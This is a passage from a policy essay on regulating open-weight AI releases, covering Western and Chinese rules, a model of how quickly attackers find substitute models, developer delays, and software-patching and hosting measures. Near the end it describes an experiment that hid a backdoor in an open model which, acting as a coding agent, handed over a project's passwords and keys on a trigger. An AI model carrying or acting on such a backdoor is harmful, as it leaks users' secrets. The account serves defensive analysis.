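California and New York have gone further. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires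 developers to wait before publishing weights or specifically requires them to attack their own weights. But California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a developer's promise there to test modified weights would be enforceable. That also gives cautious developers a reason to leave the promise out.

### China

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until November 15. The proposal exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for seven weeks when the ministry made the proposal.

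In answers to reporters, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) warned that AI-driven tools for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure and could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained them. It proposed banning exports of that technology and requiring licences for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a general model that is good at both writing malicious code and finding vulnerabilities. If they do, the ban could stop a Chinese company from publishing the next GLM, but it may cover only specialised tools.

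The draft has other tests for general models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026) lists three, any one of which makes a model restricted: at least 10^26 calculations of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Kimi K3 is over the parameter threshold, while GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, is far under it. The ranking is an odd criterion for a safety rule, since a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming less dangerous.

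Restricted status would not delay open weights much, because the ministry wants open-source releases to get automatic licences almost as soon as the company files. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls cover deploying a restricted model on servers abroad but not use through apps and programming interfaces.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by October 23, a week after the announcement, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered models it had not yet released, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The form covers the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and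 the expected price, so a company can register a model before release without proving anything about its safeguards.

The exemption for public technology may even speed up releases. A developer that expects a strict final list has a reason to publish weights before the list is final, because it doesn't cover published weights.

| Rules | Testing after modification | Delay before weights | Action after release |
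|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Code asks for safeguards that resist retraining | Optional | Incident reports, possible recall |
| US federal policy | Draft advice only | No | Voluntary |
| California and New York | Only if the developer promises it | No | Incident reports |
| China's draft | No | Licence needed, nearly automatic | Public technology exempt |

### Is one country's restraint pointless?

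Opponents of restrictions argue that if American companies stop publishing capable weights, attackers will download Chinese ones instead. Commey's model can roughly estimate this effect. It treats theft, purchased access and rival releases as separate routes to a substitute, and if the routes are independent, their yearly rates can be added together.

Suppose an attacker would get an adequate substitute from American open releases 0.6 times a year, from Chinese releases 2.4 times, and from theft or purchased access 0.5 times. These rates are invented, but they reflect China's lead in open models. The average wait would be 12 months divided by the total of 3.5, or about 3.4 months.

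| Who stops publishing | Total rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.5 | 3.4 months |
| American developers | 2.9 | 4.1 months |
| Chinese developers | 1.1 | 10.9 months |
| Both | 0.5 | 24 months |

American restraint alone gains about three weeks, so the opponents are nearly right about that case. If Chinese developers have already stopped, American restraint gains 13 months. A country's restraint is worth much more when the other country also holds back, which is a reason to negotiate rather than give up.

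The opponents' case also depends on which model the developer is withholding. An American company that withholds a model no better than GLM-5.3 protects almost nobody. Withholding the strongest American models protects more people, because nobody can download anything as good. Open models trail closed ones only because the leading companies don't publish their weights. If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos 5, that lag would disappear whatever Chinese developers did.

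A country that holds back its open models does put itself at a disadvantage. Saxe, for example, worries that Western companies would end up running Chinese models on their servers. For models well behind the open frontier, this disadvantage probably outweighs the benefit of a three-week delay.

### What moved Z.ai and Moonshot

Chinese developers have shown some restraint that no foreign law required. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for 11 days while selected partners tested the model, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The EU's Act can apply to both companies, but it required neither step.

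Their own government may have had some influence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, under way since June 2026, about limiting foreign access to China's best models. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, took part, along with Alibaba and ByteDance. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. A company in those talks has good reason to look responsible before officials decide, and it also has customers abroad to reassure. Analysts at the research firm Trivium China described Chinese open models as under pressure from both governments, with Beijing moving to limit their spread abroad and Washington moving to restrict their entry into the US. The timing is consistent with government influence, but no direct evidence connects the talks to either company's decision.

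Commercial incentives also explain part of it. In Commey's model, a company weighs its profit against only the share of the harm from its release that it expects to bear itself, through lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. Suppose a two-week delay costs $1 million in lost business and prevents $50 million of harm. The company will wait if it bears more than 2% of that harm. If a six-month delay costs $100 million because a rival overtakes the company, and prevents $300 million of harm, the company will wait only if it bears more than a third. Short delays are cheap enough for a company to volunteer, and may even be profitable if it keeps its best model to itself for a couple of weeks.

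The lengths of the delays seem to reflect business routine more than a judgement about patching. Moonshot waited about as long with K3.1 Pro as with K3, even though K3.1 Pro did far better on its exploit test. If Moonshot had based the delay on the danger, it would presumably have waited longer for K3.1 Pro. Still, Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners during its wait, which a purely commercial delay would not have required. Moonshot also published a comparison that revealed how little its data removal had achieved.

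This record makes it hard to defend the claim that Chinese developers will never hold anything back, though nothing in it suggests that companies would volunteer for a 90-day delay. The commerce ministry has also said that it wants to work with other countries, on equal terms, on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. A government that wanted a longer delay from both sides could start talks on that basis.

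### Measures that don't depend on developers

Governments can also reduce the harm from published weights by making the software that people would use them to attack more secure. This helps against every model, including stolen models and those from countries that don't sign any agreement.

Software that installs its own fixes shortens patch lag without anyone having to decide to update. Unlike a delay in publishing weights, automatic updates keep working for the next flaw and the next model. The main objection is that a bad update spreads just as fast. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage but slows the fixes. A factory controller can't safely update itself while the production line is running.

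**Duties on software vendors.** The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are using, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also supply security updates throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years, and install them automatically by default where practical. These rules address the vendors' incentive to patch late that Arora, Telang and Xu modelled. But most of the duties apply to products that reach the market after that date, and the machines least likely to get a fix are already installed. A deadline can also produce poor patches. PHP's developers had 71 days to fix PHP2Shell and still had to repair an incomplete patch in November.

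By November, 4,458 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers had no known patch. If each took six hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, writing the patches would cost about $2.7 million, or roughly 15 engineers for a year. Even if the true cost were ten times that, a government or a large AI company could easily afford it. But newly hired engineers would need time to learn the code and earn the maintainers' trust. The work is spread over hundreds of projects, and a volunteer who has looked after one for a decade may not want to merge a stranger's patch to its memory handling. Paying the existing maintainers would avoid that problem if they were willing to give up their other jobs.

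**Limits on hosts.** A government could order sites such as Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model. This would probably stop some opportunists, who use whatever is easy to find, but it would do little against a gang, because people would still share copies through other sites and countries. It could also leave defenders with less trustworthy copies. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to check a model file's cryptographic signature, to confirm that it matches the one its developer published, before testing how the model behaves. It also describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small open model. When the model was running as a coding agent and met its trigger, it handed over the project's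 passwords and keys. A ban that removed the official, signed copy would push a hospital toward unofficial copies that could contain such a backdoor. Requiring sites to verify signatures and label modified models would help defenders more, although it would not stop an attacker who wants a modified model.

Companies that run open models for paying customers are a more promising target for rules than download sites. When Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, none of the companies serving it refused. A government could require such companies to check identities, keep logs and respond to signs of an attack, which would restore some of the supervision that publishing the weights removed. The main objection is that serious attackers would move to private machines, but they would need a lot of hardware, and many would have to rent it. Extending the identity checks to rented chips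 would reach more of them, but a company that rents out machines can't see what customers run without inspecting their data. The victim of a break-in might also have to rent chips, and would want to keep its evidence private, as Hugging Face did.
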